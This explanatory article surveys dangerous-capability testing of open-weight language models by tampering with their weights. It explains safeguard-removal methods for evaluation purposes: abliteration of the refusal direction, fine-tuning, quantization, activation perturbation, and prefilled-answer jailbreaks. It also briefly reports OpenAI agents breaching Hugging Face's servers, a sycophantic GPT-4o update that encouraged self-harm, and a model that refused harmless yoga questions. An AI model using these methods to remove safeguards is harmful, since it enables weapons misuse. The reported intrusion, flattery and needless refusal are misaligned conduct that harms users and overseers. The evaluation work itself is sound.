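# Testing open-weight language models for dangerous capabilities by modifying their weights

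## Open weights, safeguards and dangerous-capability tests

An open-weight language model is one whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download, run and change. Developers, governments and independent researchers test language models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They usually send prompts to the model as its developer released it. For an open-weight model, this misses part of the risk, because someone who wants to misuse the model can retrain or edit it first. Some testers therefore change the weights as a misuser might, then measure what the altered model can do.

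### Weights, activations and the order of training

A language model is a neural network, which means many layers of simple processing units with numbers on the connections between them. Each of these numbers is a weight, or parameter, and it sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next. When a user enters text, the software turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them through the layers. In the simplest kind of layer the calculation is

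h_out = f(W · h_in)

where h_in is the list of numbers that arrives, W is the layer's table of weights, and f is a fixed function that keeps the layers from collapsing into a single multiplication. The lists h are the activations. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the activations arise afresh for every text.

People who can use a model only through a website can change only the text they give it, and trying to draw out a behaviour this way is called an input-space attack. Someone who has the weights can also use model tampering, which means changing the weights W or altering the activations h while the model runs.

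The weights are a file, which can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill about 5.6 terabytes, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Even a version compressed to half a byte per parameter needs about 1.4 terabytes, more than any single consumer graphics card can hold. Anyone can get the weights of the largest models, but far fewer people have the hardware to change them. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

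The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the numbers in W. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever its output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. The developer then refines the base model in post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) and reinforcement learning (rewarding some outputs and penalising others).

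Refusal training happens in this later stage. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining them, until it also declines similar requests it was not trained on. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, says that most open and closed models go through some training of this kind. He gives weapons, chemicals and drugs as examples of topics developers try to steer models away from.

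By the time refusal training starts, the model has already learned whatever biology, chemistry and computer code its pre-training text contained. Refusal training changes when the model uses that knowledge, but may leave the knowledge itself largely intact. An ability that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting is called a latent capability.

The stages also differ in cost. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and they cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning a DeepSeek model on the outputs of a stronger model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays only for the fine-tuning.

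### Which safeguards come with a download

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can build safeguards around the model as well as into it. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system may include a filter, a separate program that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. The developer can also watch how customers use the service. After Anthropic found that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it said it had banned and reported accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

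Filters and account monitoring don't come with the weights. A developer may publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, but the person running the model decides whether to use it, and the developer has no account to ban and no logs to read. Refusals come from the weights themselves, so they are included in the download, but a user who wants to remove them can. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". That goes a little too far, because an ordinary user who doesn't modify the model will still encounter its refusals.

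Besides refusals, a developer can build other safeguards into the weights by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by using unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot withdrew cybersecurity data from the model's training to limit malicious use. On Moonshot's own test, xdev-bench-hard, the released version solves 81% of the problems, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction.

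Both figures come from Moonshot, and the gap between them is modest. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of an earlier one, Kimi K3. This is another reason for caution, because leaving data out of the new round of training would not by itself remove anything K3 had already learned.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can change what the developer built into them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, that a user can fine-tune a model to alter its outputs at minimal cost and effort. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small changes that standard evaluations often missed. Another method, abliteration, removes refusals by deleting the internal direction that carries them. Many people can simply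 download a model that has already been modified this way. CBS News found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

Licences are a weak substitute. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this case as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence permits modification, fine-tuning and redistribution. Metro Libre reports two conditions, both commercial. Large companies that sell the model as a service must sign an agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name.

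### No recall

If the developer of a closed model discovers a dangerous behaviour, it can change the model or its filters for every user the same day. Open weights have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. The developer can take down its own page and publish a safer version, but it cannot change or delete the copies that other people have made, and those people can keep copying them indefinitely.

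Users have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey of open models. Nearly all of this activity is presumably harmless, and the freedom to modify models is much of the reason for releasing weights. When agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that open models strengthen defenders and that policymakers should not prohibit them. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with the claim that open weights make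 safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

Open weights cannot be recalled once they are released, so testing them before release is especially important. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release. Özcan and colleagues note that the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users. The test results also have to hold up for longer than those for a closed model, because the weights will still be in circulation when people have found better ways to modify them.

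### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in early November 2026, is arguably the strongest open-weight model. Moonshot reports that it scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IT之家 reported that Agent Arena, an outside ranking that estimates a model's quality from real users' working sessions, put it first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall.

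Its nearest rivals include GLM-5.3 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both Chinese. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The newest entrant is Amazon's Ergo. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* presents it as a cheaper alternative to the closed models it trails. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Ergo 177 days behind. Dangerous-capability tests matter most for models this close to the frontier.

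### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specific harmful thing, or substantially help a person do it. Red-teaming is a looser exercise in which people play the adversary and look for any way to elicit harmful behaviour from a model or bypass its safeguards. The two overlap in practice, but a red team that gets an answer to a forbidden question has shown only that a safeguard failed. A capability evaluation tries to determine whether such an answer would be of any use to someone making a weapon.

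Much of the research on tampering uses WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a test whose initials stand for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It consists of multiple-choice questions with four options each, so a model that picks at random scores about 25%. All scores have to be read from that floor. If a model has the knowledge to answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

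s = k + (1 − k)/4

and a score of 40% therefore corresponds to real knowledge of only 20% of the answers. A score of 70% corresponds to 60%.

The multiple-choice format takes little compute and gives the same result each time, which suits experiments that repeatedly modify and retest a model. Testers usually compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the four answer letters, so the model does not have to write an answer. However, the benchmark is only a proxy, as its name indicates. The questions cover knowledge close to hazardous work, and picking the right option out of four is far easier than planning an experiment or getting it to succeed in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evaluation gap" of this sort, in which benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

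For cybersecurity, testers can have the model do the task itself. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a computer system with deliberate security flaws, and the player must exploit them to retrieve it. Security professionals train with these exercises. A program can check the flag, and the chance of guessing it is practically zero. To take part, a language model needs scaffolding, software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. The score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffolding.

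A Security, an Israeli company, ran a closely related test in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The company generated new web applications, each with 14 planted vulnerabilities, so that no model could have seen them in training. It ran each model three times inside its own four-agent attack system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run, but across all three runs GLM-5.3 found every vulnerability at least once, while Gemini found no more than 93%. Attackers can usually try more than once, so comparing only single-run averages can leave out an important difference between models. This is one vendor's test on its own system and does not establish that open-weight models are better at hacking in general, but it casts doubt on the assumption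 that they are far enough behind closed models to be safe.

Developers use such results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or withholds release. Setting the threshold in advance is meant to settle the response before there is a finished product to sell. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and add that most risk-management efforts remain voluntary. Several companies released models that year with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

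For a closed model, "additional safeguards" can mean better filters and closer monitoring. A developer about to publish weights has only the safeguards inside them, which users can remove, so the decision to publish depends much more on the capability score. That score depends on which version of the model the testers examined. The uploaded version will refuse many questions. A version with the refusals removed may answer them, and one trained further on specialist material may answer them better. An attacker with enough data and money could teach the model things it never contained, but the score would then reflect the attacker's resources more than the developer's release. Testers have to choose how much modification to test, and prompting the uploaded version covers only the case of no modification.

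## Why testing with prompts understates the risk

Testing an open-weight model only by prompting the released version can understate what someone could get from it, for two independent reasons. Testers can't try every prompt, and people who have the weights can also modify the model. Even a test that covered every possible prompt would leave out the modified versions.

### More than prompts

The coverage argument has three premises:

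1. A misuse test should cover whatever a misuser could realistically do.
2. Someone who has the weights can realistically modify the model.
3. Some modifications bring out abilities or behaviour that prompting the released version does not.

If all three premises hold, a prompt-only test misses part of the risk. The first is close to a definition of the tester's job. On the second, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have found variants trained for malicious tasks, in addition to the thousands of models with their safeguards removed. Even for a very large model, only one person with enough hardware has to make the change and upload the result.

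The third premise is empirical. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning, sometimes on harmless data, produced harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe as released. Other models may not respond the same way. If prompts already bring out everything a model can do, modifying it reveals nothing more, and the argument fails for that model.

Developers have not always acted on this argument, even when about to publish weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 was not reported to involve tampering.

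### Too many prompts to try

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible strings of 20 tokens, more than the roughly 10^80 particles in the observable universe, a comparison Che and colleagues also make. Most of these strings are gibberish, but some known attacks are gibberish too, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long.

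The search argument depends both on the number of possible prompts and on the irregular way language models respond to them. Engineers don't need to try every possible load on a bridge, because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30. With a language model, a small change to the prompt can turn a refusal into a full answer, so even a thousand refusals are weak evidence about the next prompt. Unless someone can prove that the untested prompts are harmless, the worst behaviour a tester has found is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour the model can produce.

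One successful prompt shows that a model can do something, but any number of failures shows only that those prompts did not work. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models under the same conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many requests, for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. An attacker with a larger budget might still find one, as might someone with less money but a better method.

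### The chain of lower bounds

The two arguments fit into one line:

best score over tested prompts ≤ best score over all prompts ≤ best score over all prompts and all edits within a budget

To write this in symbols, let s(M, x) be the score of model M on a capability test when the tester uses prompt x. T is the set of prompts that the tester tried and X the set of all prompts. E is the set of edits that a given budget of money, data and skill allows, and e(M) is the model after edit e. Then

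max{ s(M, x) : x in T } ≤ max{ s(M, x) : x in X } ≤ max{ s(e(M), x) : x in X, e in E }

The left inequality holds because T is part of X, and trying more prompts can raise the best score but never lower it. The right inequality holds because leaving the weights unchanged counts as an edit. Most edits would probably make the model worse, but the maximum on the right is still at least as high as the unmodified model's best score.

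The chain applies to a model's true scores, but measured scores are noisy. A tester who tries a hundred prompts on the same few questions and keeps the best result may report a score that is too high by luck. Testing the best prompt on new questions avoids most of this problem.

It is easy to conclude from the chain that a tampering test must give a higher score than any prompt could. This is a mistake, because the tester has tried only some edits, with only some prompts:

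best score over tested edits and tested prompts ≤ best score over all prompts and all edits within a budget

The measured tampering result is only a lower bound on the last term of the chain. It can be lower than the middle term, and even lower than the best result from ordinary prompt testing.

For example, Che and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. It scored 70% on WMDP-Bio without any attack, 75% under the best of five input-space attacks, and 71% under the best of six tampering attacks. A tester who ran only the tampering attacks and reported 71% as the worst case would have been at least four points too low, because the possible combinations of prompts and weight edits include using the best prompt with the weights unchanged.

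Nobody had suppressed this model's biology knowledge, which is probably why tampering recovered so little. On most versions that the researchers had trained to forget biology, tampering raised the score far more than prompting did. Testers should therefore use each method alone, also try prompts on the tampered versions, and report the highest score.

Tampering makes searching easier because weights are continuous numbers, and a standard calculation gives the direction in which to nudge each of them. Someone looking for a better prompt has to swap one token for another and see what happens. Che and colleagues found that their tampering attacks needed less computation than the leading input-space attacks. They also found that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with that of input-space attacks, so tampering tests can be informative even about models that only the company can modify.

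### Testing beyond expected use

Che and colleagues base part of their argument on safety engineering. Engineers should test a safety-critical system under stress at least as severe as it will face in use, and preferably more severe. They design buildings, for example, to carry several times the expected load, to allow for whatever they failed to foresee.

Modifying a closed model's weights tests it beyond its expected use, because customers normally cannot touch them. If the model stays safe even then, this gives some reassurance about prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Users of open-weight models do modify the weights, and the licence often allows it, so testing these models only with prompts leaves out part of their expected use.

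The analogy with loads is limited because prompts and weight changes can't be ranked on a single scale, as the Llama result shows. A beam that survives a heavy load will survive a lighter one, but a model that withstands the tampering its testers tried may still fail a prompt test. Testers therefore need to run tampering tests in addition to prompt tests.

There is also no set amount of tampering that every good model should withstand. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so every model would fail a tampering test that put no limit on either. The test has to specify that limit, much as a building code specifies the load a building has to carry.

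### When prompts already get past the refusals

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a difficult case for the coverage argument. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested it for FAR.AI in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026). When they asked the model directly for help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack, it complied 0.3% of the time. When they wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

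A language model produces one token at a time, based on all the text before it, including any words someone else has put into its answer. Refusals usually come at the start of an answer, so if the answer already opens with agreement, the most likely continuation is the requested help.

Placing text in the model's answer is still an input-space attack, because only the text changes, but having the weights makes it easier. On an ordinary chat website, the company's software decides where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, and the user cannot write in the answer. Some services for programmers allow it. Someone who runs the weights controls the entire text, so for an open-weight model "all prompts" has to include text placed in the model's own answer.

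The result is strong evidence for the search argument. A tester who tried only direct requests would have recorded a compliance rate less than 1/300 of the highest rate FAR.AI found. But when a few lines of text get harmful help on 99.4% of requests, removing the refusals from the weights can raise the rate by at most 0.6 percentage points. FAR.AI had similar results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, when prompt attacks that required little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. *Security Stress Test*, its account of those tests, adds that one fixed string works for many requests.

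Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 with both prompts and weight changes. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, a deceptive prompt worked in 64% of cases, and writing the opening of the model's reasoning for it worked in 92%. After abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusals, the model still refused 6% of requests. Editing the weights was therefore little or no more effective than adding text. Anthropic sells competing models, and it reports that the same attacks failed against safeguarded versions of Claude.

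Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, apparently accepted dangerous tasks without any attack. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that it refused none of the tasks it was set in offensive cyber or in dual-use biology, which serves both legitimate research and weapons work. The finding comes from a TechCrunch report relayed in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

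The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a less sweeping conclusion in July 2026. It tested the safeguards only with prompts and called them mixed, because they allowed help with developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) but blocked some other requests. Both findings could be correct if the two organisations set different tasks.

Because the model has so few refusals left to remove, the remaining question is how much changing its weights could improve its ability. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, helped CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without refusing. But according to CAISI, K3 reached only step 17 of 32 on average in an attack on a simulated corporate network, while the most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. Abliteration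 would probably have made little difference to K3's score, but further training might have raised it substantially.

Z.ai has more or less run this experiment on GLM-5.2. In the tests by the two government institutes, GLM-5.2 produced no full exploit on ExploitBench, which uses 41 vulnerabilities in the V8 engine of Google's Chrome browser. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai then trained its successor, GLM-5.3, to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. In a statement quoted by SemiAnalysis, Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain comes from post-training. When Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model produced 50 full exploits in 410 runs, close to the 56 that Anthropic's own Mythos produced.

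Different evaluators ran these tests, so some of the improvement may come from better scaffolding or more attempts, but it seems unlikely that better prompts alone would have improved GLM-5.2 that much. Z.ai had the staff, data and computing power of a leading AI company, which very few misusers have. The comparison shows how much weight changes can achieve on a large budget, but not what a small group could achieve.

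Kimi K3.1 Pro may have similar room for improvement. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning environments. Moonshot says this lowered the model's score on its internal cyber test by 9.5 points. Writing the opening of the model's answer cannot replace the missing training, but someone with suitable data might be able to recover part of the loss by training the model further. Testers would learn little from removing refusals in models that already comply this readily, and more from training them further on the dangerous subject.

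### Leaks and fine-tuning services

People can also tamper with closed models. Someone can steal or leak the weights, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies examples and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples jailbroke OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5. Several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite also used such services. On this view, singling out open-weight models for tampering tests is unfair.

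A company that sells fine-tuning lets its customers change a closed model's weights, so its tests should cover what they could do with that access. This justifies testing more closed models but doesn't justify testing fewer open ones. The company can still inspect the training examples, reject a training job, use its filters and account controls, and withdraw a model. As an example of withdrawal, Casper and colleagues cite a GPT-4o update that OpenAI reverted in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

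A leak removes these controls, and whoever obtains the weights can then do everything that the holder of an open-weight model can. But a leak may never happen, and the developer can make one less likely by spending more on security. The developer of a closed model can therefore weigh an alarming score on a tampering test by the chance that an attacker will ever be able to change the weights, which for an open-weight model is 100% from the day of release.

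## The ways to modify a model, and what each can show

Tampering with a model means changing either the weights W or the incoming activations h_in in the layer calculation h_out = f(W · h_in). Che and colleagues define it this way, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for a toolkit that runs tampering attacks on open-weight models and scores the results.

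The definition does not depend on intent, so a company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for customer service has also tampered with it. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. They counted an attack as successful if the modified model complied with more harmful requests and lost at most 10% of its score on a general test. Each model, including five that researchers had hardened, was vulnerable to at least one attack. The study measured compliance with harmful requests, not dangerous capabilities.

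Most tampering needs little computation. Che and colleagues counted the forward passes (running text through the model) and backward passes (calculating how each weight should change) that each attack used. They attacked only versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Automated prompt search guided by gradients | 2,560–25,600 | 10–50 |
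| Prompt search by another language model | 1,920 | 0 |
| Perturbing embeddings or hidden states | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, full or LoRA | 1–16 | 1–16 |

The fine-tuning figures are slightly too low, because the paper's list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps. Fine-tuning still took far fewer passes than any automated prompt search. But a prompt that a person writes needs no search, so tampering is not always the attack that takes the least compute.

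### Training the weights further

In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. For each batch of examples, the software computes a loss L, which measures how badly the model predicted the desired text. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

W′ = W − η · ∂L/∂W

where η sets the size of the step. The main cost is memory. Besides the weights, common training methods store a gradient and two running averages for every weight. At two bytes per number, a model with 27 billion parameters therefore needs about 216 gigabytes for training, compared with 54 gigabytes for the weights alone.

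The training data determines what full fine-tuning can show. Training the model on answers to harmful requests shows whether someone could train its refusals away. Training it on biology papers shows how well it could do after being taught the subject, so a high score may partly reflect knowledge from the papers.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, reduces the cost by freezing W and training a small add-on:

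W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, the setting Che and colleagues used, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W contains. A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 to 4,096. The add-on can therefore respond to at most 16 independent features of its input, which is often enough for a change as simple as no longer refusing.

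The computer still has to hold the whole model in memory, but it needs gradients and running averages only for the add-on. After training, the user can add BA to W to get an ordinary model of the original size, or share the add-on as a small separate file. LoRA shows roughly what full fine-tuning shows, but for an attacker with less hardware.

The two methods do not always give the same result, so testers have reason to run both. Che and colleagues did this on 65 models that researchers had derived from one Llama model and trained to forget hazardous biology. The better of the two fine-tuning results was at least as high as the best of five input-space attacks on 64 of them. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt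 might achieve, although nobody has shown that this holds for models unrelated to that Llama model.

Fine-tuning on harmless text uses the same procedure with different data, such as encyclopedia articles or ordinary conversations. It shows whether a safeguard survives normal customisation by people who mean no harm. It can also help show whether a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge still has it. If the model's score on hazardous biology rises after training on unrelated encyclopedia articles, the articles are very unlikely to have taught it the answers.

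Reinforcement learning needs no example answers to copy. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This suits cyber tasks, where a program can check whether an exploit worked. It takes more computing and labor than training on a few examples, because the model has to generate every attempt in full and someone has to build the tasks and the grader. It can show how far a model might improve through practice, as GLM-5.3 did in Z.ai's cyber environments. Neither Che and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues included reinforcement learning among their attacks, though OpenAI has used it to test its own open-weight models. Low scores in the two academic studies are therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve with reinforcement learning.

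### Removing and rounding weights

People usually prune or quantize a model to make it smaller or faster. Both methods change the weights, so they count as tampering, and they can undo a safeguard by accident.

Pruning sets some weights to zero. Che and colleagues removed the 15% that mattered least, judging each weight by its size and the size of the inputs it usually receives. A weight of 0.5 that receives inputs of about 0.01 contributes about 0.005 to the result, so it is removed before a weight of 0.1 that receives inputs of about 1, which contributes about 0.1. Pruning adds no information to the model, so if a suppressed ability comes back afterwards, it was still there, and the suppression depended on weights the model didn't otherwise need.

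Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values, only 16 at half a byte per weight. Che and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which this rounding brought back knowledge that unlearning was supposed to have removed. This can happen when unlearning changed the weights only slightly. For example, if the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, both round to 0.3, and the change disappears. Testers should check the quantized model even if they are not worried about skilled attackers, because many people can run a large model at home only if it is quantized.

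### Perturbing the activations

Someone who runs a model can also leave the weights as they are and alter the numbers passing between the layers. The attack adds a list of numbers δ to an activation:

h′ = h + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the added list and ε is the largest length the tester allows. An attack on the embeddings changes the first lists, which the software looks up for each token, while an attack on the hidden states changes lists deeper in the network. Both attacks use backward passes to find the δ that best brings out the behaviour.

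Without a size limit, δ could overwhelm the prompt and carry the answer itself, and the tester would learn little about the model. Che and colleagues also used one δ for all questions, so that it could not hold the answer to any particular one.

An embedding attack is like a prompt written in words that don't exist. Each real token corresponds to one of a fixed set of lists of numbers, but δ can take the model to points between them. The attack shows whether some internal state close to the normal ones brings out the ability, even if nobody has found a prompt that produces it.

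The tampering results that correlated with input-space results on the 65 models came from these perturbations, from pruning and from fine-tuning on harmless text. Che and colleagues predicted a model's worst result under input-space attacks from its results under four other attacks. The correlation between prediction and outcome rose modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83, when the four included tampering attacks. Tampering results correlated less well overall with results under the UK institute's secret attack, and the correlation was strongest for pruning and harmless fine-tuning.

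### Removing the refusal direction

The most widely used activation change comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the activations as it processed harmful and harmless instructions, averaged each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction that points from harmless towards harmful.

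If r is this direction, scaled to length 1, the following operation removes it from an activation h:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

The term r · h measures how far h extends along r. Take a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then r · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and

h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new activation has no component along r, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. Its component at right angles to r is unchanged. This removes one of the two dimensions in the toy model, but only one of 4,096 in a model with 4,096 numbers per activation.

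When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to answer them. When they added the direction while the models processed harmless instructions, the models refused those too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the experiments are good evidence that the direction causes refusal, because removing and adding a direction that merely accompanied refusal would not have had these effects.

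The same change can be made permanent in the weights. Each layer adds its output W · a to a running list called the residual stream, where a is the list the layer's last matrix receives. Replacing W with

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

gives W′ · a = W · a − (r · (W · a)) r, which is the same removal applied to the layer's output. If no layer ever writes anything along r, and the embeddings have had the same treatment, the running total contains nothing along r either. Abliteration usually means this permanent version. It also shows that weight changes and activation changes are sometimes two ways of doing the same thing.

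On a set of 159 harmful requests, the edit raised the success rate for three Qwen models from 7–10% to 78–84%. It needed no harmful answers to train on and no backward passes, and it cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers caution that their results may not extend to larger or newer models, and that the direction may represent something like "danger" rather than refusal itself.

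A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), found a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests. Some components of refusal remained after one direction was removed. However, pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect on how often it refused. One edit can therefore remove most refusals but leave some.

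Abliteration estimates how a model would score on a capability test if it stopped refusing. It adds no new knowledge, so a higher score most likely comes from ability the model already had. An unchanged score is harder to interpret. Refusals may not have been lowering the score, the edit may have failed to remove them, or it may have damaged the model's ability. Testers need to measure the refusal rate again after the edit to rule out the second possibility.

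### Do newer models resist abliteration?

The developer of Heretic, a popular abliteration tool, has reported that removing directions works increasingly badly on the latest models. His alternative, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), fits a change to each matrix so that its outputs for harmful prompts resemble its outputs for harmless ones, without looking for a direction. If newer safety training did resist abliteration, testers would need stronger attacks for newer models, and model developers could take some credit for the improvement.

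*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested the claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. Every method had the same nominal budget of 100 search trials and the same limit on how much it could change the model's first predicted token on harmless prompts. An automatic judge then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each model still refused. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model kept more of its refusals.

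| Older and newer model | Before editing | After removing directions | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The newer models show no general trend towards resistance. The OLMo pair fits the developer's account best, because the newer model resisted the removal of directions but not ARA. In the larger Qwen pair, ARA lost more of its effect than the removal of directions did. The newer Mistral model refused more than its predecessor before editing and about as much afterwards.

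Most of these differences are uncertain. Young ran each method only once on the larger models. When he repeated the searches on the smallest pair, refusal rates typically moved by about 9 points and in one case by 25, and the 14-point difference after ARA disappeared. Only the OLMo increase stood out from this variation under both of his ways of estimating it. The Gemma increase came entirely from malicious-code prompts he had compiled himself, and it reversed on the public prompt sets. Nobody checked the automatic judge's labels by hand.

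Testing with only one method can be misleading. Gemma-4-31B refused 89.3% of the harmful prompts before any edit and 90.1% after the simplest method of removing a direction, so a tester who tried only that method might have reported a robust safeguard. When modified with ARA instead, the model refused 0.6%.

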